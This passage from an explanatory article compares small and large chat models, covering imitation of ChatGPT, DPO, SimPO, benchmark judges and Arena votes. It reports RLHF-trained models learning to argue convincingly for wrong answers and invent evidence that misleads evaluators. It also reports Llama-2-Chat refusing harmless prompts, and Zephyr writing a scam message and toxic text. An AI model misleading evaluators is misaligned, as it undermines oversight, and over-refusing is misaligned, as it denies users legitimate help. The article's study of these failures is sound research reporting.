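| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 150 million tokens, the imitation model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. It had picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone much earlier, but it lacked the knowledge to justify it.

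One of the study's examples shows how this can affect an answer. The question is how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another method for learning from rewards. REINFORCE adds up the reward that followed a series of actions and makes those actions more or less probable accordingly. The total depends partly on luck, so learning is erratic. An actor-critic algorithm adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. If a robot earns 8 points where the critic expected 10, the algorithm makes the action less likely, although 8 points might look good in isolation.

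ChatGPT's answer has an overview, three numbered points, including one on what the critic does, and a summary. It is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with four bullet points that each contrast the two methods, but all four are wrong. One describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, which is the difference the user was asking about. The comparison would look clear and confident to someone who had to ask the question, though an expert would notice a mistake in the first bullet.

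Imitation models also learned ChatGPT's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text as the imitation data increased. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-13B gave toxic continuations to 82.6% of prompts designed to elicit them, but to only 2.5% after it was trained on ShareGPT conversations. ChatGPT's own rate was 27.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had learned to refuse too readily.

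In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later measured directly how often people miss errors. They trained two 7B models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two options and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. The table gives results before and after RLHF.

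| Task and source of the reward | Incorrect judgements | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence for them.

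Researchers dispute how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and others examined the original study's code for their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The group reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer base model and full passages, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original study had found no improvement.

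*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many developers have to shorten texts in this way, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. But a model that cannot know the answer has little to learn except how to persuade, so the increases in the table are poor evidence about RLHF with adequate information. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming experiment or the other version of the question-answering experiment.

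This dispute does not affect the figures from before RLHF. Evaluators who had the passage and a financial incentive to be right still accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Crowd workers who are asked only which answer they prefer have even less reason to look for mistakes.

### Size, base quality and better data

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that better base models would improve open assistants more than further imitation would. They used model size as a stand-in for base model quality, but acknowledged that better training text or methods could also improve it. The step from their smallest model, the 1.5B GPT-2 (2019), to the 7B LLaMA (2023) doesn't isolate the effect of size, because much more than the parameter count changed.

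Wang and colleagues separated the two factors better by training a range of base models on the same mixture of examples, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. GSM tests school mathematics, and the win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Base model | Base training text (tokens) | MMLU (%) | GSM (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 | 25.9 |
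| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | 49.3 | 40.5 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 1.4 trillion | 57.7 | 53.0 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 59.2 | 59.0 | 61.8 |

The first four models are almost the same size, but the best has more than twice the win rate of the worst. Llama 2 7B, trained on twice as much text as LLaMA 13B, roughly matched it. The base model therefore mattered as much as Gudibande and colleagues believed, but developers could improve it without adding parameters.

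Size still made a large difference within the LLaMA family. Going from 7B to 65B more than doubled the GSM score and raised the MMLU score by 14 points. GPT-4's preferences only partly reflected these gains. The 65B model scored six points higher than the 30B model on GSM, but its win rate was slightly lower.

Training data could outweigh a large difference in model size when GPT-4 judged the answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a 65B model only on examples written by people. GPT-4's judgments gave it a win rate of 43.4%, below the 48.6% of the 7B model trained on the full mixture. But the 65B model did better when 18 researchers and students marked individual answers as acceptable, meaning that they did what the user asked and contained no significant errors. GPT-4 may have preferred the smaller model partly because of the length and variety of its answers. Across the 13B models that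 Wang and colleagues trained on different datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer.

The claim that broad imitation leaves tested capability unchanged has held up less well. Wang and colleagues found that training LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations alone raised its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3% and its GSM score from 14.5% to 27.0%, although its score on a multilingual test fell. Their MMLU prompts contained no solved examples, so the base model may have lost points because the task was unclear. This is a less likely explanation for the gains Zheng and colleagues found, because their prompts did include solved examples, as those of Gudibande and colleagues had. In their tests, training LLaMA-7B on 184 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations raised its MMLU score by about 9 points, and training on 370 million raised it by about 12.

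These results conflict with the flat scores that Gudibande and colleagues found with up to 150 million tokens of largely similar material. The small difference in quantity is unlikely to explain the conflict, which may come from differences in the selection of conversations or in the training settings. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can bring significant gains if the data cover a wide range of skills, but agreed that the existing datasets did not bring open models close to the best proprietary ones. Even their 65B model scored 59.2% on MMLU, against 67.9% for ChatGPT.

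### Reasoning transfers more easily than facts

Gudibande and colleagues tested only SFT on ordinary chat answers, and they noted that other uses of a teacher might work better. One is to distil the teacher's preferences between answers, as the developers of Zephyr did later in 2023. Another is to train on the teacher's written reasoning, which shows the student the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), developers now routinely train smaller open models on reasoning from the strongest models, and this has become a leading low-cost way to give them specialised abilities. Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about problem solving is therefore out of date.

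*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation helped the smallest models most and improved 7B models by only about 1.3%. It also found that the teacher model needed expertise in the task, but that a stronger teacher did not reliably produce a better student.

Facts remain harder to pass on, as Tang and Yang (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They studied a method in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next token. To separate knowledge from skill, they invented facts by making tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits. Because the entries are random, the student has to memorise each one and cannot work it out from the others. The skill was to combine several entries in a branching calculation,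 which requires the student to hold one result while working out another.

The experiment used four students with 0.6B to 7B parameters. When the teacher had the extra skill, the students solved 79% of branching calculations of kinds they had never seen, compared with under 1% when the teacher had nothing new to teach. When the teacher had learned extra tables instead, the students correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables. On real tests, the same method raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

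The method's training objective, called reverse KL, accounts for much of this. It weights each possible token by the probability the student assigns to it, so a correct answer that the student gives almost no probability has little influence, even if the teacher gives it a very high one. With forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, the students learned far more of the new facts. SFT on a teacher's text works much like forward KL, since it makes whatever the teacher wrote more probable. Training like that used for Alpaca and Vicuna can therefore add facts, but only those in the examples, and a few tens of thousands of conversations contain a tiny part of what ChatGPT had learned.

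## Zephyr-7B against Llama-2-Chat-70B

Alpaca and Vicuna learned only from a stronger model's answers. In October 2023, Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face also used a stronger model's judgements about which answers were better to train Zephyr, a 7B model. Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than Meta's Llama-2-Chat-70B, which they considered the best open model trained with RLHF. It had a tenth of the parameters and was trained without human labels. This became the best-known claim that a small chat model can match a large one.

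### Meta's human labels and Hugging Face's automatic ones

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples, with prompts and answers written by hired annotators. Annotators then made more than 1.4 million comparisons, each time writing a prompt and choosing between two answers (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). A July 2023 post by Arena cites an estimate that these comparisons cost Meta about $8 million.

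Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model may not reward both full answers and refusals of dangerous requests well. Meta used the helpfulness score unless it had tagged the prompt as risky or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, in which case it used the safety score.

Llama-2-Chat went through five rounds of RLHF. In the first four, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the chat model on that answer as in SFT. In the fifth round, Meta added PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Meta trained the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat on the 70B model's selected answers, so they were partly distilled from it.

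Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B by training Mistral 7B, a base model that Mistral AI had just released, in three stages. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo. A model trained on all of them made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unwanted answers and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

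The second stage produced the preferences from UltraFeedback, another public collection, which has 64,000 prompts with answers from four different models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and following the instructions. For each prompt, the Zephyr team marked the answer with the highest average score as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and the two answers in each pair easier to tell apart.

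The third stage was DPO on these pairs. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the SFT model. For any reward r(x, y), mathematicians can write down the chat model that best meets this goal:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

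Compared with the SFT model, the best model makes an answer y more probable the higher its reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

A reward can therefore be read off from how much more or less probable an answer has become since SFT. The only obstacle is Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice because it covers every possible answer. But the loss that OpenAI used for its reward model, −log σ(r_w − r_l), depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference. Substituting the formula into the loss gives the DPO loss:

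loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x) ) )

Here π is the model in training, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. Each training step needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to two stored answers, so the chat model does not have to generate any text.

Suppose the preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was after SFT, and the rejected one is a twentieth as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are about +2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the value Zephyr's developers used, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. At the start of DPO, both logarithms were 0, so σ was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

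With such a small β, the two logarithms must differ by about 22 for σ to reach 0.9, so the model has to move a long way before the loss becomes small. The loss depends only on this difference. Logarithms of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, although the preferred answer would have become less probable.

After one pass through the preference pairs, Zephyr ranked nearly all of them correctly, a sign that it had begun to memorise them. Its MT-Bench scores still improved with further training, and the final model was trained with one pass of SFT and three of DPO. The team used MT-Bench scores to compare training lengths, so the published score is probably a little too high.

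### Where Zephyr won and where it lost

Tunstall and colleagues report one win for Zephyr and two losses on the main tests. The margins for AlpacaEval are standard errors.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-Chat-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (% won) | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 92.7 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 61.4 | 69.8 |

The difference on AlpacaEval is small enough to be chance. However, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a wider gap with one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge. Zephyr scored 86.3% and Llama-2-Chat-70B scored 94.5%.

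By contrast, the eight-point gap on MMLU, a test of knowledge, is probably much too large. The 69.8% given for Llama-2-Chat is probably a base-model score, since it is close to the 68.9% that Touvron and colleagues report for the Llama 2 base model. A copy of the Arena table from November 2023, hosted by Hugging Face (2023), gives the chat model 63.0% and Zephyr 61.4%. Ivison and colleagues measured 60.9% and 58.6%, respectively. Zephyr was therefore about two points behind.

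The MT-Bench lead came mostly from two of the eight categories, according to scores from Ivison and colleagues.

| MT-Bench category | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-Chat-70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.10 | 3.15 | +1.95 |
| Mathematics | 4.45 | 3.30 | +1.15 |
| Role-play | 8.20 | 7.50 | +0.70 |
| Extracting information | 7.45 | 7.25 | +0.20 |
| Science and technology | 9.03 | 8.93 | +0.10 |
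| Writing | 9.35 | 9.30 | +0.05 |
| Humanities | 9.63 | 9.63 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning | 5.60 | 5.80 | −0.20 |

Coding and mathematics account for nearly four fifths of the total difference. Across the other six categories, Zephyr's average lead is only 0.14. Llama-2-Chat was even weaker than Zephyr in coding and mathematics, which Zephyr's developers single out as its weak points. They were comparing Zephyr with proprietary models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 7.05 in both categories.

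Tests with checkable answers support the coding result but not the mathematics one. On HumanEval, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts works, Ivison and colleagues measured 54.3% for Zephyr and 52.1% for Llama-2-Chat-70B. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Zephyr solved 28% of the problems and Llama-2-Chat-70B solved 59%. MT-Bench has only ten mathematics questions, each with a follow-up, so its result may depend on which ones it includes. The GSM8K prompts also contained eight solved examples, which may have helped one model more than the other. Still, GSM8K is far larger, and a wrong answer is less likely to get credit for a plausible explanation.

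Zephyr's developers chose an example to show the benefit of DPO, but it also shows DPO's limits. In the example, a startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. After SFT alone, the model gave the total as $16,000. After DPO, it set out the sum correctly and got $12,000. When asked how much the startup would invest in the third year if it halved the amount again, the DPO model correctly answered $2,000, but added that the three-year total would be $12,000, although the three amounts it listed add up to $14,000.

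Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its use of GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Both biases could have favoured Zephyr, because GPT-4's scores had determined which answers Zephyr was trained to prefer, and Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers were on average 2.5 times as long as GPT-4's.

### Alignment or a better base model

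Tunstall and colleagues tested the effect of each training stage by leaving some of them out.

| Training on top of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one pass | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| The same, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| Final Zephyr, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |

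Without SFT, the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. In one example it answered the question and then printed the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The third row is more informative about DPO, because there the model was trained on the answers GPT-4 preferred but no rejected ones, and its scores fell. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to have mattered, not just the additional good examples.

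After SFT, Zephyr-7B was 0.22 points behind Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, and DPO put it 0.48 ahead. Zephyr needed preference training to overtake Llama-2-Chat-70B, but another 7B model had already nearly matched it with SFT alone. Mistral AI's own assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 6.84, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat-70B.

Much of Zephyr-7B's performance comes from its base model, Mistral 7B. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested several base models in the same way. Mistral 7B scored 62.7% on MMLU, compared with 44.3% for Llama 2 7B and 54.7% for Llama 2 13B. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B solved 33% of the problems, compared with 14% for Llama 2 7B and 21% for Llama 2 13B.

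Ivison and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment. They trained Llama 2 models of three sizes on a mixture of 326,000 examples, some written by people and many by GPT models, and called the resulting models Tülu 2. They then applied DPO with the same preference data and settings as Zephyr. Their results can be compared with those of Meta and Hugging Face.

| Base model | Post-training | MT-Bench |
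|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's RLHF | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 SFT | 6.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 SFT, then Zephyr's DPO | 6.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr's SFT and DPO | 7.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's RLHF | 6.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tülu 2 SFT | 7.49 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tülu 2 SFT, then Zephyr's DPO | 7.89 |

On Llama 2 7B, three recipes gave almost the same score, about a point below Zephyr's. Tülu 2 and Zephyr used different SFT data, so the base model may not explain the whole gap. But Zephyr's preference training alone was clearly not enough to make every 7B model match Llama-2-Chat-70B.

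The 70B rows matter even more for the claim about size. With SFT on the Tülu 2 mixture, the same 70B base model scored well above Meta's RLHF version on MT-Bench, and also above Zephyr. Adding Zephyr's DPO recipe raised the score to 7.89. Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether their method would work on a model this large, and within a month Ivison and colleagues showed that it did. Zephyr had beaten a 70B model whose particular training did not bring out what the base model could do on MT-Bench.

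The Tülu 2 models share a training recipe, and the larger ones scored higher on almost every test. Between the 7B and 70B models trained with DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 85% to 95%, MMLU from 51% to 68% and GSM8K from 35% to 72%. The exception was TydiQA, a multilingual test, where the score fell from 44.5 at 7B to 35.8 at 70B. The improved SFT mixture raised average scores by 13% at 7B but only 1% at 70B, compared with an older mixture from the same group. Good post-training data may therefore narrow the gap between sizes, though it remained wide on these tests.

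Llama-2-Chat-70B's MT-Bench score soon became easy to beat. Hu and colleagues built MiniCPM, which has 2.4 billion non-embedding parameters. It scored 6.89 on MT-Bench after SFT, just above Llama-2-Chat-70B, and 7.25 after DPO, which mainly used UltraFeedback. Its average on tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning fell slightly during DPO, from 52.3% to 51.6%. On MMLU it scored 53%, about eight to ten points below Llama-2-Chat-70B.

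### How voters ranked the models

People's votes did not confirm Zephyr's win. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues published Arena ratings for Llama-2-Chat-70B, Zephyr and three other models built on Mistral 7B. Each model's later rank comes from Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, which had 427 models.

| Model | Base model | Rating, 2023 | Votes | Rough margin | Rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
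| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | Llama 2 70B | 1,105 | 2,922 | ±12 | 373 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | Mistral 7B | 1,083 | 2,250 | ±14 | 379 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Mistral 7B | 1,077 | 4,662 | ±9 | 368 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B | 1,075 | 1,180 | ±19 | 374 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | Llama 2 70B | 1,069 | 8,659 | ±7 | 378 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral 7B | 1,045 | 8,412 | ±7 | 399 |

The 2023 ratings came without confidence intervals, so the margins in the table are estimates. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, and the estimates are scaled from Granite 4.1 8B, which had a margin of 10 points from 4,134 votes in 2026.

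Llama-2-Chat-70B led Zephyr by 24 points, with a combined margin of error of about 10, so voters did prefer the larger model. But the lead was small for a model with ten times as many parameters. At 24 points, Llama would be expected to win 53% of votes, or between 52% and 55% given the margin of error.

The other three Mistral-based models were 6 to 14 points ahead of Llama-2-Chat-70B, but none of these leads exceeds its combined margin, which is 12 points for OpenChat, 15 for Starling and 20 for OpenHermes. The order also changed over time. In the Hugging Face copy of the table from one month earlier, OpenChat was 6 points behind Llama instead of 8 ahead. By 2026 Starling had fallen to one place below Llama, while OpenChat was ten places above it and OpenHermes four. The safest reading is that voters rated the best Mistral-based 7B models, which did not include Zephyr, about level with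 Llama-2-Chat-70B.

MT-Bench scores would not have predicted which of these models Arena voters preferred. Mistral-7B-Instruct matched Llama-2-Chat-70B on the benchmark but ranked 410th in 2026, 32 places below it and just above Llama-2-Chat-7B. Zephyr and Mistral-7B-Instruct have the same base model and parameter count as OpenChat, which ranked 368th, so the differences in their ranks reflect post-training. Arena's current ratings correct for style, which may have lowered Zephyr's rank because its answers are long, but Zephyr was already behind Llama-2-Chat-70B in 2023, before Arena introduced the correction.

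Votes, like MT-Bench scores, suggest that Meta's recipe didn't get the most out of its base model. In 2023, Tülu 2+DPO 70B was 36 points ahead of Llama-2-Chat-70B and 60 ahead of Zephyr, so it would be expected to win 55% and 59% of votes against them. Yet by 2026 OpenChat was ranked five places above Tülu 2+DPO 70B. Later votes, different opponents or the style correction could each have changed the order. If the two models really are level, a 7B model on the newer base had caught up with a 70B model on the older one, even though the larger model had been trained with DPO.

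### Whether refusals cost Llama-2-Chat points

Llama-2-Chat had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking where to buy a can of coke. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama-2-Chat-70B fully refused 38% of them, and it called the coke request harmful and illegal. Without that system prompt, which Meta later withdrew, it still refused 14%. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 0.8%, but it also complied with very dangerous requests.

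These prompts were designed to provoke refusals. Meta found a false refusal rate of only about 0.05% on its ordinary helpfulness prompts, although the rate was much higher on its own borderline set. Few MT-Bench questions are likely to have caused a refusal, and GPT-4 gave Llama-2-Chat-70B more than 9 out of 10 for writing and humanities. Role-play is the most likely exception. Even if refusals explained Llama's entire 0.70-point deficit in that category, removing them would raise its overall score by only 0.09, less than a fifth of Zephyr's lead.

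Refusals could matter more in public votes, since visitors to Arena can type whatever they like. A user study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), found that people were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. The assistants in the study said they were unable to answer, which may annoy people less than a lecture about safety.

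The rating formula can be used to estimate how much refusals might lower a model's rating. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one refuses 1% of prompts and loses the vote each time. It would have lost half of those votes anyway, so its win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, and its rating drops by about 3.5 points relative to the other. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Meta measured, the effect would be far too small to notice. Refusing 5% of Arena prompts would lower the rating by about 17 points. A refusal rate slightly above 2% would be enough to account for OpenChat's 8-point lead over Llama-2-Chat-70B in 2023. Refusals may therefore have decided the close contests with the best Mistral-based models, but they cannot explain Llama's lead over Zephyr, which would have been larger without them.

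Zephyr's willingness to answer extended to harmful requests, which neither MT-Bench nor AlpacaEval tests. Its developers state that they aimed only at helpfulness and did not consider whether the model produces harmful output. Asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one that offered a free iPhone for bank details and added a note that it was for educational purposes. Llama-2-Chat refused a similar request for a scam email. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, 64% of Zephyr's responses were toxic, compared with none of Llama-2-Chat-70B's. The preference data alone do not explain Zephyr's rate, because Tülu 2 7B had a rate of only 0.5% after DPO on the same data.

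## Gemma-2-9B SimPO and benchmarks scored by a language model

GPT-4 had graded Zephyr above a 70B model that voters liked slightly better. Gemma-2-9B SimPO, a 2024 model, shows how much such grades can change when model size stays the same. Researchers tested a 9B model before and after a round of preference training, using two benchmarks judged by a language model and two tests with checkable answers. Visitors to Arena also voted on both versions.

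In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started from Gemma-2-9B, Google's open-weight chat model. Gemma generated up to five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, the collection used for Zephyr, and ArmoRM, an 8B reward model, scored them. The researchers marked the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trained Gemma on these pairs.

### How SimPO differs from DPO

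In DPO, the reward for an answer depends on how much more probable it has become since SFT. But a chat model has no access to its earlier self when it writes, only to its current probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that the two can disagree. After DPO, in almost half of the training pairs that the DPO reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO uses this average as the reward:

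r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, π is the model in training and β sets the scale. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The target margin γ is how far training tries to raise the preferred answer's reward above the rejected answer's. The formula does not use the SFT model, so developers do not have to keep a second model in memory.

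Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −40. The rejected answer has the higher total mainly because it is shorter, and each extra token lowers the total. The average per token is −0.6 for the preferred answer and −0.8 for the rejected one. Multiplying by β = 2.5 gives rewards of −1.5 and −2.0, a difference of 0.5. Without a margin, the loss would be −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47. With a margin of γ = 1, it is −log σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.97, so training does more to separate the answers even though the model already ranks them correctly.

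Dividing by length mattered more than the margin in a test on Mistral 7B. Removing the margin lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 16.8%, while removing the division by length lowered it to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive answers.

SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model trained without a reference model is freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned the settings carefully, but they acknowledge that it could happen.

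### The judge's scores and the public's votes

AlpacaEval 2 uses the same 805 prompts as the original AlpacaEval but compares models with a much stronger baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge. Its main score is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, judging the pair in both orders.

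| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B with DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B with SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

SimPO raised the model's scores by 21 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 18 on Arena-Hard, both judged by a language model, and left its scores in school mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged. Three different learning rates all gave an AlpacaEval 2 score between 71% and 72.4%, so the result did not depend on a single lucky run. Training with DPO on the same preference pairs produced most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly all of it on Arena-Hard, so the preference data probably mattered more than SimPO's formula.

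Arena votes allow a direct check on AlpacaEval 2 scores, because the benchmark's opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, also has an Arena rating. The ratings below come from Hugging Face's copy of the April 2025 Arena table. The last column shows how often each model would be expected to win a vote against the same GPT-4 Turbo, calculated with the rating formula.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena rating | Win rate predicted from votes (%) |
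|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B SimPO | 72.4 | 1,216 | 45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 55.0 | 1,256 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.1 | 1,192 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 50.0 | 1,250 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5 | 1,247 | 50 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 1,207 | 44 |

The judge's figures imply that SimPO raised Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from about half to nearly three quarters, a gain of about 160 rating points. By the votes, the win rate rose from 42% to 45%, a gain of 24 points, and Gemma remained the weaker model. The results on Arena-Hard are similar. By the judge's figures, Gemma's win rate against the original GPT-4 rose from 41% to 59%, or about 129 rating points, while the votes predict a rise from 51% to 54%.

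Some of this difference could come from the prompts, since Arena's visitors ask different questions from those in AlpacaEval. Prompts probably don't explain much of the gap on Arena-Hard. On Arena's hard prompts alone, SimPO led plain Gemma-2-9B by 16 points in October 2025, with a combined margin of error of about 13.

The 24-point gain among voters is still well outside the combined margin of about 7 points, and it nearly closed the 28-point gap to Gemma-2-27B, a model three times the size. SimPO also finished 9 points ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the same table, a ranking that corrects for style also placed SimPO level with Gemma-2-27B and ahead of the other two models, so voters were responding to more than headings and length. However, Gemma-2-27B did not receive the same extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

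SimPO's improvement looks larger in ranks than in ratings. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO lifted Gemma-2-9B from 36th to 25th place in September 2024, making it the highest-ranked model below 10 billion parameters. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked the SimPO version 314th, with Gemma-2-27B 302nd, Llama-3-70B-Instruct 316th and plain Gemma-2-9B 324th. The SimPO version's ten-place lead over plain Gemma-2-9B is 24 rating points, which predicts that it would win only 53 of every 100 votes between the two.

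### Length control as a regression

AlpacaEval's judge strongly favored long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the 805 prompts in as much detail as possible and as concisely as possible. The detailed answers won 64.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, and the concise ones won 22.9%.

Their correction starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer:

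P(win) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh( (L_m − L_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × D_x )

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model m and the baseline b, which is GPT-4 Turbo. In the second, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from more length. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, D_x, because some models do relatively better on harder ones.

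After fitting the regression to the judge's past decisions, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.4, and its answer is one standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, the regression predicts a win with probability σ(−0.4 + tanh(1)) ≈ 59%. Without the length term, the probability drops to σ(−0.4) ≈ 40%, so the model was favored only because its answer was longer.

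This correction brought the GPT-4 Turbo scores for concise and detailed answers much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also reversed some wins by open models over large proprietary ones. A preference-trained model built on Mistral, whose developers picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt, had an uncorrected win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus. After the correction, it scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4%.

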